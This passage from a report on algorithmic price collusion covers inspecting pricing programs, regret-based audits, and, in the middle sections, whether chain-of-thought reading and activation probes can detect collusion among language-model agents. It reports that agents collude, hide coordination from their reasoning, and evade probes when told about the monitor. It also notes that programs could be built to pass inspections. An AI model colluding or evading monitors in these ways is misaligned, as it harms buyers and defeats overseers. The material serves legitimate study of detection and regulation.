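A court could forbid a firm to punish rivals for cutting prices while still allowing it to look at their prices. In the linear example from the section on high prices without punishment, a seller's most profitable response to a rival's price cut of 0.10 is to lower its own price by 0.025. A program that lowered its price by 0.20 would be harder to defend as ordinary competition. To apply such a rule, a court would have to know the most profitable response, which depends on demand and costs. It would also have to allow for honest mistakes, since a badly trained program can overreact without deterring anyone.

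Criminal liability could also be unfair. Price-fixing can carry prison sentences in the United States, and it would be hard to justify imprisoning a manager who had no idea that a program would learn to punish price cuts. Much of that objection would be met if firms faced only civil liability, starting once they had been warned about their programs, but buyers would then have no claim for what they overpaid before the warning.

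## What can one algorithm's policy reveal about the price it will produce with others?

Harrington's proposal to outlaw certain pricing programs assumes that a court could recognise one by examining it. Harrington argues in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents* that collusion lies in firms' strategies and not in their prices, which suggests that an inspector should read the programs. But the market price depends on every seller's policy, so even a very simple policy can lead to quite different prices with different rivals.

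### Copying the rival's last price

Suppose two sellers each charge either High or Low in every round. They earn 10 each if both charge High and 6 each if both charge Low. If only one charges Low, that seller earns 14 and the other earns 2. High is the monopoly price. Low is the competitive price, because a seller earns more in any single round by charging Low, whatever its rival does.

An inspector may find that one seller's program always charges what its rival charged last time, a policy game theorists call tit-for-tat. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, point out that with two prices, a program that reacts only to its rival's price can follow just four policies: always Low, always High, copy the rival, or do the opposite. The copying seller's profit depends on which of these the rival follows.

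| Rival's policy | Opening prices | What happens | Copying seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Both High | Both stay High | 10 |
| Copy | One High, one Low | They swap prices every round | 8 |
| Copy | Both Low | Both stay Low | 6 |
| Always Low | Any | Both charge Low from the second round | 6 |
| Always High | Any | Both charge High from the second round | 10 |
| Do the opposite | Any | Prices cycle through all four combinations | 8 |

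The inspector fully understands the policy but still cannot say whether buyers will pay the monopoly price, the competitive price or something in between.

The inspector also cannot tell whether the seller has chosen well. Against a rival that always charges High, copying earns 10 a round, while always charging Low would earn 14. Against another copying program, with both prices at High, cutting the price once gains the seller 4 in that round. If the seller then goes back to High, it earns 2 instead of 10 in the next round, so the cut pays only if the discount factor is below 0.5. If the two programs stayed the same but buyers were more sensitive to price, so that undercutting earned 17 instead of 14, the cut would pay at any discount factor below 0.875.

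### Policies that were visible but hard to describe

In the 2020 Q-learning experiment, Calvano and colleagues could look up what each algorithm would charge in every situation, including those that never arose, but they still found the policies hard to describe. Each policy assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 situations, so there are 15²²⁵ possible policies, a number with 265 digits.

The learned policies also varied a great deal between sessions. Each pair of algorithms had settled on its own long-run prices and responded to departures from them in its own way. The average policy across sessions was therefore almost flat, with fairly competitive prices throughout. Calvano and colleagues also considered averaging only the sessions that had settled on the same pair of prices. This average has a spike at that pair and lower prices elsewhere, but no other recognisable pattern.

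Someone who read one of these policies in isolation could easily take it for a keen competitor's, since many of its entries would be low prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that how two algorithms coordinate depends on their shared history, and that it may be better to study their policies in pairs.

### Drawing two policies as one graph

To study a pair of algorithms, they drew a directed graph, which is a set of dots joined by arrows. Each dot stands for the two prices the sellers charged in the last round, and its arrow points to the two prices they will charge next. Once the algorithms have stopped exploring and learning, they always respond to the same prices in the same way, so exactly one arrow leaves each dot. Following the arrows eventually leads either to a dot whose arrow points back to itself, where prices stay constant, or to a cycle, where the same sequence of prices repeats.

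The High/Low market has four dots. If both sellers copy, the High–High and Low–Low dots each point to themselves, and the two mixed dots point to each other. If one seller instead always charges Low, every dot leads to Low–Low within two steps.

The graphs in the 2020 experiment had 225 dots. In the session Calvano and colleagues used as an example, every dot led to the same long-run prices, in six steps on average and 18 at most. Wherever the sellers started, their prices first moved towards a similar low level and then climbed. In 92% of all sessions, the algorithms likewise returned to their long-run prices from any starting point, and in 98%, fewer than three of the 225 dots led anywhere else.

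Opening prices therefore affected these trained pairs much less than they affected the two copying programs, but the choice of partner had a large effect. Calvano and colleagues split up the trained pairs, matched each algorithm with one from a different pair, and turned exploration off. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, not far above the 12% that rounding alone can produce. They describe the coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". An inspector who read an algorithm just before and just after it changed partners would have found the same policy both times.

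The graph also shows how much an inspector can learn from one policy. Knowing one seller's policy gives one of the two prices at the end of each arrow, so each arrow can lead to 15 dots instead of 225. Two prices can last only if each seller would repeat its own price, so the inspector can rule out every pair at which the inspected seller would change its price. For the copying program, this leaves High–High and Low–Low. The rival's policy and the opening prices determine which of these the market reaches, if either.

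### What an inspector can learn from one program

| Question | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| What data does the program use? | The program |
| How many past rounds does it remember? | The program |
| How does it respond to a rival's price cut? | The program |
| What goal does it pursue? | The program, including its learning rule |
| What price will the market reach? | Every seller's policy and the starting prices |
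| Would a price cut pay? | The rivals' policies, demand, costs and the discount factor |
| Is the policy a best response? | The rivals' policies, demand, costs and the discount factor |

For an inspector looking for collusion, an algorithm's response to a price cut is the most tempting evidence to use and the easiest to misread. Banerjee built learning programs whose behaviour would be easy to interpret. Each program classifies the last eight rounds as one of 375 situations, based on both sellers' price levels and the direction and persistence of the rival's recent price changes. It then chooses one of six moves, such as matching the rival's price or undercutting it by one step. In the usual two-seller market, the programs' prices settled at an average of 1.65, above the competitive price of 1.47.

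Banerjee then forced one seller's price down by about 0.16 for five rounds. By the end, the other seller had lowered its price by about 0.06. When Banerjee instead forced the price up by the same amount, the other seller raised its price by about 0.10. Banerjee interprets this as the other seller punishing cuts and following increases, unlike standard Q-learners, which punish both.

But a competitive seller would move its price in the same directions. Under this market's demand formula, a seller that charged its most profitable price each round would lower its price by about 0.07 in response to the same cut, from a starting price of 1.65. The learned response was no stronger, so it does not by itself show that the algorithm was punishing the cut. Better evidence of a reward-punishment scheme comes from a separate test, in which Banerjee forced a cut and calculated the profits that followed.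 The cut was unprofitable, but establishing this required both sellers' policies and the demand formula.

### The learning rule and the learned policy

If a program learns, an inspector can read its learning rule, its current policy, or both. The learning rule shows what the program is designed to maximise, how it experiments and whether it can store a rival's past prices.

Knowing an algorithm's learning rule can help predict the likely outcome. In the 2020 experiment, for example, Q-learners without memory set prices close to the competitive level. But the same rule can lead to very different results. In Frick's simulations, only some pairs of algorithms with the same rule learned to deter price cuts.

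The price also depends on the market. In a second experiment, Banerjee added an intermediary that collects commitments from buyers and offers them to any seller willing to undercut its rival by enough. A seller that accepts keeps those buyers for a while even if its rival retaliates. The programs had the same learning rule, inputs and available moves as before, and no information about the intermediary. Their average price fell from about 12% above the competitive level to about 6% above it, and the price cut that had been unprofitable before became profitable. Reading the learning rule could not have predicted this difference, because the rule was the same in both experiments.

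A learned policy is more specific, but it can quickly become outdated. In the 2020 experiment, the policies that the re-matched algorithms brought to the new pairing accounted for the drop in profit gain to about 20%, but not for the recovery that followed as they kept learning. The algorithms settled at a profit gain somewhat below 85%, in less than a tenth of the time they had originally needed.

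A Q-learner's table also contains indirect information about its rival, since the rival's past retaliation lowers the entry for a price cut. But an inspector can't assume the entries are accurate. The price a Q-learner has settled on always has the highest entry, even if a cut would earn more, as it would have for Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers.

A neural network has no such table, but an inspector can still feed it a series of past prices and record the prices it sets. Frick's learners, though, draw their prices at random from a continuous range, so the inspector would have to repeat each test many times to find out which prices they usually set.

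### How much an inspection reveals about each route

How much an inspector can learn from one program depends partly on why prices are high. The inspector can find a fixed rule, such as "never undercut this rival," or a learned response to a rival's price cuts by examining the program alone. But knowing whether the learned response deters price cuts also requires knowing the rival's policy and the demand.

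When high prices come from a mistake, an inspector can often find the mistake but not tell how it will affect prices. An inspector can see that the demand formula used by Baek and colleagues' sellers leaves out rivals, but the same formula can lead to the competitive price or the monopoly price, depending on the sellers' price histories. An inspector can also see that a Q-learner has no memory and therefore cannot punish, but not whether it and another learner have become stuck at a high price together.

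A program's speed is easy to establish, but it affects competition only if rivals are slower. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm whose program reprices faster than its rival and commits to a policy for several periods. The firm chooses the most profitable policy that its rival will find worthwhile to go along with. In a case like this, one policy can reveal much more if the inspector assumes that the rival acts in its own interest. For instance, the inspector can then predict, without seeing the rival's policy, that a patient rival that knows it faces the copying program will charge High.

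The seller that prices at random and the no-regret learner that adapts to it are the hardest case, because an inspector who searched for threats would clear both. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover strategies that contain no explicit threats.

A shared program is the easiest case, because inspecting it once covers several sellers. Harrington and Ortner (2025) analyse a data company that designs a pricing algorithm for competing firms to earn as much as it can from licensing. An inspector could examine such a program to find out whether it pools the firms' confidential data, as RealPage's did, and whether it calculates prices from the demand facing each firm or from the demand facing all of them together. Finding that it uses the demand facing all of them together would be close to direct evidence of joint pricing.

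Even then, the inspector might not know what buyers will pay, because the software's customers can reject its recommendations and competitors that use other software also affect the price. In the High/Low market, an inspector who learned that both sellers had bought the copying program would still need to know their opening prices to tell whether they will earn 10, 8 or 6.

### Inspecting every seller at once

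With every seller's policy and a good model of demand and costs, a computer can follow the arrows from every starting point and find the resulting prices. It can also hold the rivals' policies fixed and calculate each seller's best response, as Calvano and colleagues did. If sellers choose from 15 prices and remember one round, the graph would have 3,375 dots for three sellers and 50,625 for four, which is still a small calculation. The difficulty described so far therefore comes from seeing only one seller's policy, and would largely disappear if an inspector could see them all.

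Calvano and colleagues suggest that a competition authority or court that suspects collusion could demand the programs and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. They think this could reduce the risk of punishing innocent firms, and so might justify stricter enforcement.

Real markets would make such a test harder. The inspector would have to collect all the programs at about the same time, because learning programs change. Some policies choose prices at random, so the test would predict a range of prices. The model of demand may be the weakest part. A price cut can change profit by only a few percent or less, and estimates of demand for a real product are rarely accurate enough to show whether the change is a gain or a loss. The general level of prices should be easier to predict than whether each policy is a best response.

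### Programs that can read each other

If inspectors can read pricing programs, competitors might be able to as well. In the model in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016), each firm commits to an algorithm for a while, its rivals may discover the algorithm, and the firm can revise it from time to time. Salcedo concludes that collusion is inevitable within certain ranges of the model's parameters, meaning that the firms' long-run joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

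The High/Low market shows how this could happen. Suppose seller A's program always charges Low, and seller B has a chance to revise its own. Charging High would earn B only 2, but B can switch to copying A's price and still earn 6, because it will keep charging Low. When A's turn comes, it reads B's program and sees that B will match any price. A can then switch to copying too and open with High, after which both earn 10. Lamba and Zhuk use this sequence to explain why permanent low prices are not an equilibrium in their model. The sellers never exchange a message, and each only has to know the other's program and expect it to stay the same for a while.

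Lamba and Zhuk note that when a pricing program reacts only to its rival's current price, the rival can work out the whole policy without seeing its code, by trying each price once and watching the response. If both programs react within minutes, the experiment costs very little.

The conclusion that collusion is inevitable depends on strong assumptions. Calvano and colleagues object that it requires each algorithm to be able to decode the others from time to time while the others stay unchanged, and they call the practical relevance of the result controversial. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, add that the result applies when firms revise their algorithms extremely rarely. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a discount factor of 0.5 between revisions means that a firm revises its algorithm once in 20 years on average. If firms revise five times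 a year, a wide range of outcomes is possible.

Even in that model, some collusion survives if each firm considers only its rival's current program when revising its own, ignoring earlier programs. Each firm then earns at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly its monopoly profit or more. The more modest conclusion, that firms may find it easier to collude when they can read each other's algorithms, is therefore reasonably well supported in theory. It is also a reason for a regulator to keep any programs it collects confidential, since publishing them would let competitors, as well as buyers, see how firms set prices.

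### Can safe programs make an unsafe system?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite the 2020 pricing experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on AI safety from the Cooperative AI Foundation, as one example of how groups of AI systems might acquire goals or abilities that nobody could attribute to any one member. They argue that making each system act as its user wishes is not enough to make them safe together. Behaviour that is tolerable in one system can add up to serious harm across many, and an inspector who examines only one of them may miss it.

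They also ran their own experiment, in which each model behaves well by itself. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Like the re-matched pricing algorithms, each model had learned a behavior that worked only with a partner that had learned the same one.

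When pricing programs coordinate, their owners gain and buyers lose, whereas driving programs that fail to coordinate leave everyone on the road worse off, including the programs' owners. A seller that checked whether its pricing program was doing what the seller wanted would find nothing wrong, so better testing by sellers would not protect buyers.

Hammond and colleagues also use the German petrol stations as a case study, and write that the results strongly suggest the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. That claim is stronger than the data can support, because the researchers who studied the stations never saw the software. Hammond and colleagues are more careful about collective goals in general, calling their discussion quite speculative and saying they know of no examples involving advanced AI agents. They also warn that techniques for identifying one system's goal may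 not work for a goal that exists only in the group.

In the pricing research, one seller's program is rarely enough to predict the price, but its features can affect which prices are likely, as the amount of experimentation did in Wu and Zeevi's simulations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a 2026 review of safety tests, goes further than this research supports, stating that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion and similar effects.

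Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI systems together before they interact in the real world. They expect commercial secrecy to get in the way, because competing developers would have to cooperate, and suggest that governments could help arrange the tests. Pricing software adds another reason to involve a public body, because competing sellers who exchanged their programs to test them for collusion would be giving each other the information that makes collusion easier in Salcedo's model.

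## Can reading a language model's reasoning or activations detect collusion?

Inspecting a Q-learning pricing algorithm reveals a table of profit estimates but no reasons for its prices. A language model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it names a price. An inspector with access to the model's internals can also record its activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it writes.

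A language model's reasoning or activations might reveal what its prices don't, such as whether it keeps its price high because it expects its rival to retaliate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) quotes a pricing model that said it chose its price partly because it "avoids engaging in potential price wars that could erode profit margins". This mentions no agreement or threat, and a cautious manager in a competitive market could write the same thing, though an inspector might find it suspicious.

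When Fish and colleagues inserted worries about price wars into models' plans, prices rose slightly. Garra takes this as a sign that regulators may need to examine models' instructions and reasoning as well as their code and prices. How much an inspector could learn from the reasoning depends on whether it is accurate, and on whether accurate reasoning would reveal collusion.

### What models wrote and what they charged

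Dohun Lee and Hyunwoo Park studied the first of these questions in *Faithful yet Collusive*. They ran nine models in the usual two-seller market for 300 rounds, using the same model for both sellers. Three were commercial models from 2025, and six were smaller models with downloadable weights. In each round, a model received both sellers' last prices and its own total profit, reasoned step by step and set a price. One prompt asked it to maximise long-run profit, and the other added that a lower price might attract the competitor's customers.

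Lee and Park made two comparisons. For the first, they had another language model list the causal claims in each reasoning text, for example that the competitor's price affects the seller's own demand. They then tested which of the recorded prices, sales and profits helped predict the others, and scored how well the claimed links matched the measured ones. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

For the second comparison, which concerns intent, Lee and Park used word lists to label each reasoning text as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if the two were about equal. The intent gap is 0 if the labels occur in the same proportions for the texts and the prices over the 300 rounds, and 1 if the texts and prices share no labels.

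| Model | Runs | Reported profit gain | Corrected profit gain | Match on causes | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Five other small models | 6–10 each | −0.30 to −2.20 | −0.69 to −2.90 | 0.67–0.86 | 0.33–0.46 |

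The corrected column is needed because the reported gains use the wrong benchmarks. Lee and Park put the competitive profit at 0.183 and the monopoly profit at 0.316, but in this market they are 0.223 and 0.338. On the paper's scale, two sellers would have a profit gain of 0.30 at the competitive price and 1.16 at the monopoly price, which is the highest value in the paper's data.

With either set of figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the monopoly profit, and its stated intent matched its prices well. GPT-5 explained causes most accurately and earned moderately more than the competitive profit. Lee and Park conclude that accurate reasoning does not imply competitive pricing.

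The evidence for this is thin. Each Claude model had only three runs per prompt, and GPT-5 had five. Claude Haiku's reported profit gain was 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with the other, and varied widely between runs. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between profit gain and the match on causes was −0.30. This is not statistically significant, but with only nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 or stronger in either direction to reach significance.

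### Honest reasoning that raises no alarm

Suppose a user asks a model to set prices for long-run profit. The model writes that its rival would probably follow a price cut and both would then earn less, so it will keep its price. This explanation may be completely accurate, and the model has no reason to hide anything because it is pursuing the goal it was given. A monitor that looks for deception, or for actions that contradict the stated reasons, would find neither. The loss to buyers doesn't appear in the reasoning because nobody asked the model to consider it.

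The full title of *Faithful yet Collusive* overstates the paper's results by saying that monitoring a model's chain of thought "cannot" detect collusion. Lee and Park write that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning alone, and their abstract says only that such monitoring is not enough by itself. They also didn't test whether a person or a program could pick out the colluding runs from the reasoning texts.

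The data give some reason for optimism, because a monitor that flagged cooperative language would have raised no false alarms on the six smaller models. None of them used any such language, and with the corrected benchmarks none earned more than the competitive profit on average in the two-seller market. It is unclear whether the monitor would have caught GPT-5, because the intent gap does not show how often GPT-5 wrote about cooperating.

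Both comparisons also become less informative when collusion succeeds. If two sellers stay at the monopoly price, their prices are equal and so count as neutral, just as they would at the competitive price. The test of causes can only find links between prices that change. In an example with three sellers, Claude Sonnet's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. GPT-5's prices went through a price war and a recovery, so the test had far more price changes to analyze.

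This could explain why Claude Sonnet matched less well on causes. In one three-seller run, its reasoning referred to both rivals, but the test found only one of the six possible links between the sellers' prices. A model's reasoning may accurately state that it would respond to a price cut, but if nobody cuts, that response will not appear in the prices. The low score therefore does not show that its reasoning was inaccurate.

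A firm could also make the reasoning less useful, perhaps by accident. If it penalised its model for writing suspicious phrases, the model might learn to leave them out while still charging the same prices.

### Combining activation probes across agents

Activations might reveal what the text leaves out. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* using activation probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. They recorded activations from colluding and honest agents and found the weighted sum of activations that best separated the two groups. This sum gives each new agent a score, and a higher score means that its activations look more like a colluder's.

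Since collusion involves several agents, Rose and colleagues then combined the scores across the group. One method takes the highest score. Another, for groups of four with two possible colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first method gives 3.0 and the second gives 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. Three other methods use the spread of the scores or the full activations.

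To train the probes, the researchers simulated committees of four agents that discuss a question and vote. They secretly told two of the agents to steer the vote towards a particular option, and let those two exchange private messages first. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest group, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

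For each of four models, several methods scored 1.00 on committees dealing with subjects that were not in the probe's training data. Without further training, the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on a card game in which one player passed hidden information to a partner through ordinary conversation. On other tasks, such as code review and news reporting, the best scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

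A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when false alarms must be rare. In Rose and colleagues' tests on these other tasks, the best method, used with the model that gave the best results, caught only 38% of colluding groups when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest groups.

Reading the conversation could also detect collusion if the reader had first seen examples of it. In the card game, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of 20 colluding pairs after seeing examples of committee collusion, and all 20 after seeing examples from similar card games. It raised no false alarms in either case.

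None of these tasks involves sellers setting prices. In the closest one, four analysts recommend shares to an investment committee, and two of them secretly work together to promote a company they have a stake in. These two have a private channel and are told to coordinate, while the pricing models in most experiments have no such channel or instruction. Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion includes sellers who only watch each other's prices, but they did not test that case.

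Some of these methods might also work less well in a market, because every seller may be colluding. Subtracting low scores from high ones works only if some agents are honest. In tests with groups of eight, that method's average AUROC fell from 0.68 with three colluders to 0.56 with four. If both sellers in a two-seller market collude, their scores might be almost equal.

### Collusion that nobody requested

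Tests in which nobody tells the agents to collude are more relevant to pricing. Rose and colleagues used a set-up designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents review each other's work. A software fault stops each agent from sending enough of its work for the other to check properly, but the agents sometimes approve it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of their 480 rounds as collusive.

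The probes trained on committees carried over only partly. One method scored 0.73 and another 0.64, while the other three did no better than chance. In a second test, where agents could share solutions on a message board, the first method fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and the method that compares high and low scores rose from chance to 0.74. Only four agents in the second test shared a solution, so these scores are very uncertain, but they suggest that an inspector could not know in advance which method to trust.

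Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and later reflections and found that an agent described the coordination in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. If the agents in the other rounds were colluding deliberately, a monitor that read only this text would have missed nearly all of the collusion. But Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents colluded on purpose or just showed poor judgement, in which case they would have had no coordination to write about. The same doubt arises with pricing models that keep prices high but rarely punish a price cut.

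### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

A more basic problem with the near-perfect scores on instructed collusion is that every colluder in those tests had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) set out to measure this problem.

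Rose and colleagues took two precautions, neither of which rules out the problem. They kept the instruction out of the final question to the agents, but a model's activations depend on everything it has read, including an instruction at the start of the conversation. They also showed that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents, but neither half had read such an instruction.

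Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction, followed by a sentence saying that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained by the earlier method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). When the researchers included refusers among the honest training examples, the AUROC rose to 1.00, but the new probe could have been detecting the sentence about refusing.

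To find out, they kept each agent's public messages the same, deleted the instruction and the private messages that came before them, and recorded the activations again. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may be because the probe wasn't trained on this kind of input, but most of the probe's success seems to have come from the deleted text.

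The probe also often flagged discussions in which agents received the instruction but did not act on it. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it flagged 59% of discussions in which the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of those in which they did act. Its alarms therefore depended only to some extent on the agents' decision to act.

Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents the instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. Agents that joined and agents that refused had read the same instruction, so a probe trained to separate them could not rely on it. This probe scored 0.73 when applied to colluders and refusers from the main experiment with the instruction removed. Activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision itself.

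This probe is not yet accurate enough for a practical monitor. Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one group in a hundred colluded, about two out of three alarms would be false. Training on more examples did not help, and the worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

Agents can also make themselves harder to detect. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents about the monitor, the earlier probe caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. When they also told colluders to evade the monitor, the probe caught 55%, although adjusting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

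### What this means for pricing models

Fish and colleagues did not instruct the pricing models they tested to collude, so a probe that mainly detects such an instruction would have nothing to find. A useful probe would have to detect something subtler, such as a decision to keep the price high because the rival would punish a cut.

Mohsin and Rahman came closest to this in a test where no prompt mentioned collusion. They trained one set of agents on colluders' replies and another on honest agents' replies, so only the first set learned to push for the wrong option. The probe that had mostly detected instructions separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995. So it could detect more than the words of a prompt, although it may have been responding to some other trace of the colluders' replies.

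However, the alarm thresholds transferred poorly. At the threshold set in the main experiment, this probe flagged every colluding group but also 21% to 28% of the honest ones. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but detected only 14% of colluding groups. The colluding agents had also learned from agents that were following an instruction, rather than discovering from profit alone that high prices earn more.

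The probe did no better than chance at detecting collusion that arose without any instruction, with an AUROC of 0.50 when Mohsin and Rahman tested it on conversations published by Shi, Zhang and Yang. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. Agents in the runs by Rose and colleagues almost never discussed theirs, so how much can be learned from the text evidently varies a lot between settings. Sellers who communicate only through prices have no shared conversation to read.

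A probe for pricing models would also need its own controls. A pricing prompt normally includes recent prices, so a probe trained on high-price and competitive markets could succeed just by detecting high numbers in the prompt. The committee tests had a similar flaw. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

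For a fairer test, researchers would give many copies of a model the same prompt and price history, then compare the activations of the copies that cut their price with those of the copies that did not. They would still have to decide which choices were collusive, since a competitive seller may also have good reason not to cut its price.

Both studies of activation probes assume that the monitor can record every agent's activations. A company that runs all the agents can do this, and so can an AI provider that supplies all their models. But competing sellers may use models from different providers, so neither provider could record every agent's activations. Even an excellent probe on one seller's model could show only that the model predicts that the rival will punish a price cut, which the rival's model might not do.

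## Can regulators test or prevent it one seller at a time?

A rule that each seller could follow on its own would be much easier to enforce than one that requires an inspector to collect every competitor's program. A regulator could restrict how a program responds to rivals, or check whether a seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones given what its rivals charged. It could also change the market instead of the programs.

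### Testing programs against simulated rivals

Harrington proposes a list of prohibited properties for pricing programs. A firm that used a program with any of these properties would break the law, even if sellers had made no agreement. In his simplest example, which has only two possible prices, high and low, he would prohibit any program whose price depends on the rival's last price. He does not suggest that rule for real markets, where sellers have good reasons to watch each other. He thinks the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce such a list under its existing power over "unfair methods of competition".

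Harrington expects that reading the code will reveal these properties only in simple programs such as Q-learning. An inspector would test other programs on invented market data, keeping costs and demand the same and changing only the rival's past prices. Firms could run the same test on their own programs to check whether they were complying.

The main difficulty, as with Banerjee's programs, is that a lawful reaction to a rival's price can look just like a punishment. Even the drop to 1.54 in the 2020 Q-learning experiment was roughly the most profitable reply to a rival at 1.62, so a competitive seller would have charged about the same. Before the cut, when the rival was at 1.78, a competitive seller would have charged about 1.61, while the Q-learning seller stayed at 1.78. An inspector can observe that price in a test, but needs to know costs and demand to recognise that it is higher than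 a competitive seller would charge.

Harrington is more optimistic. He argues that firms mainly want pricing software to estimate demand, adjust quickly and tailor prices to customers, and that none of this requires influencing what rivals charge later. He suggests running many learning programs in simulated markets and looking for properties that the programs have when prices are high but not when prices are competitive. Researchers would then ban those properties in the simulation and see whether prices fall.

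He would judge a candidate rule partly by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it flags a collusive program divided by the chance that it flags a competitive one. If collusion is rare, even a rule with a high ratio can flag more competitive programs than collusive ones. Suppose a rule flags 80% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones, a ratio of 8. If five programs in a hundred are collusive, it will flag four of them along with nine or ten competitive ones.

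Firms could also design programs to pass inspection. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently during emissions tests. A pricing program takes in so much data that an inspector could try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a programmer could hide collusive behaviour among the rest.

### Auditing what a seller charged

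Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the prices a seller actually charged. The auditor takes the rivals' prices as given and works out how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. This is the seller's calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret mentioned in the section on high prices without punishment. Over T rounds it is

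R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, c is its unit cost, and xₜ(p) is how much it would have sold that round at price p. The replacement rule σ assigns a new price to each price the seller used.

Their example market has two sellers, with unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. In each round a buyer arrives who values each good at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys whichever offers the better deal, or nothing. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose prices move in steps of 0.05, and the first seller spends half its rounds in each of these situations:

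| First seller's price | Rival's price | Profit per round | Best replacement | Profit with replacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.169 | 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0 |

The average gain, and so the calibrated regret, is about 0.003 per round.

The calculation leaves out how the rival would react later, so a seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation has positive regret. Two Q-learning sellers charging 1.78 could each have earned 0.032 more per round, a tenth of their profit, by charging 1.62 if the other had stayed at 1.78. Baek and colleagues' sellers, which reach high prices by misjudging demand, would also fail the test, because each could have earned more by undercutting the other. So the auditor doesn't have to find out whether threats or mistakes keep prices high.

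The audit has four steps:

1. In every round, the seller records its price, how much it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each available price. It does not have to record rivals' prices or hand over its code.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose a program charges 0.50 in 5% of rounds and sells 0.44 units on average when it does. The auditor counts 0.44/0.05 = 8.8 in those rounds and zero in the rest, which averages out to the correct 0.44 over all rounds.
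3. The auditor calculates the regret for every unit cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error, which is larger if the seller rarely tries some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level.

A regulator can still test a program that never experiments if the seller adds a small chance of a random price in each round. Hartline and colleagues prove that this reduces profit only slightly, provided the program still performs well when it misses a few rounds. The same addition would work for a language model, which normally outputs a price without giving probabilities.

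The biggest practical problem is the amount of data. With k possible prices, a highest price of P, a target regret of r, a smallest probability of π for any price and an error rate of α, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

With 19 prices up to 0.95, a target of 0.006, a 5% error rate and a program that picks at random in 1% of rounds, the formula requires about 600 trillion rounds. A seller that repriced every second would need about 20 million years. Even a seller with no regret would need a quarter of that, because the margin of error counts towards the pass mark. The formula has to hold in every possible market, so a better statistical method might need far less data, but the audit is currently a proof of principle.

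### From separate audits to a competitive price

Each seller can pass the audit whatever its rivals do. The reason for auditing every seller is a theorem that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1997. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, the long-run mix of price combinations approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. In such an equilibrium, no seller, knowing only its own price in a given round, could expect to gain by charging a different one. The theorem is about the mix over many rounds, so prices may still cycle. In the audit's version of the theorem, each seller also has a fixed set of prices and a constant unit cost.

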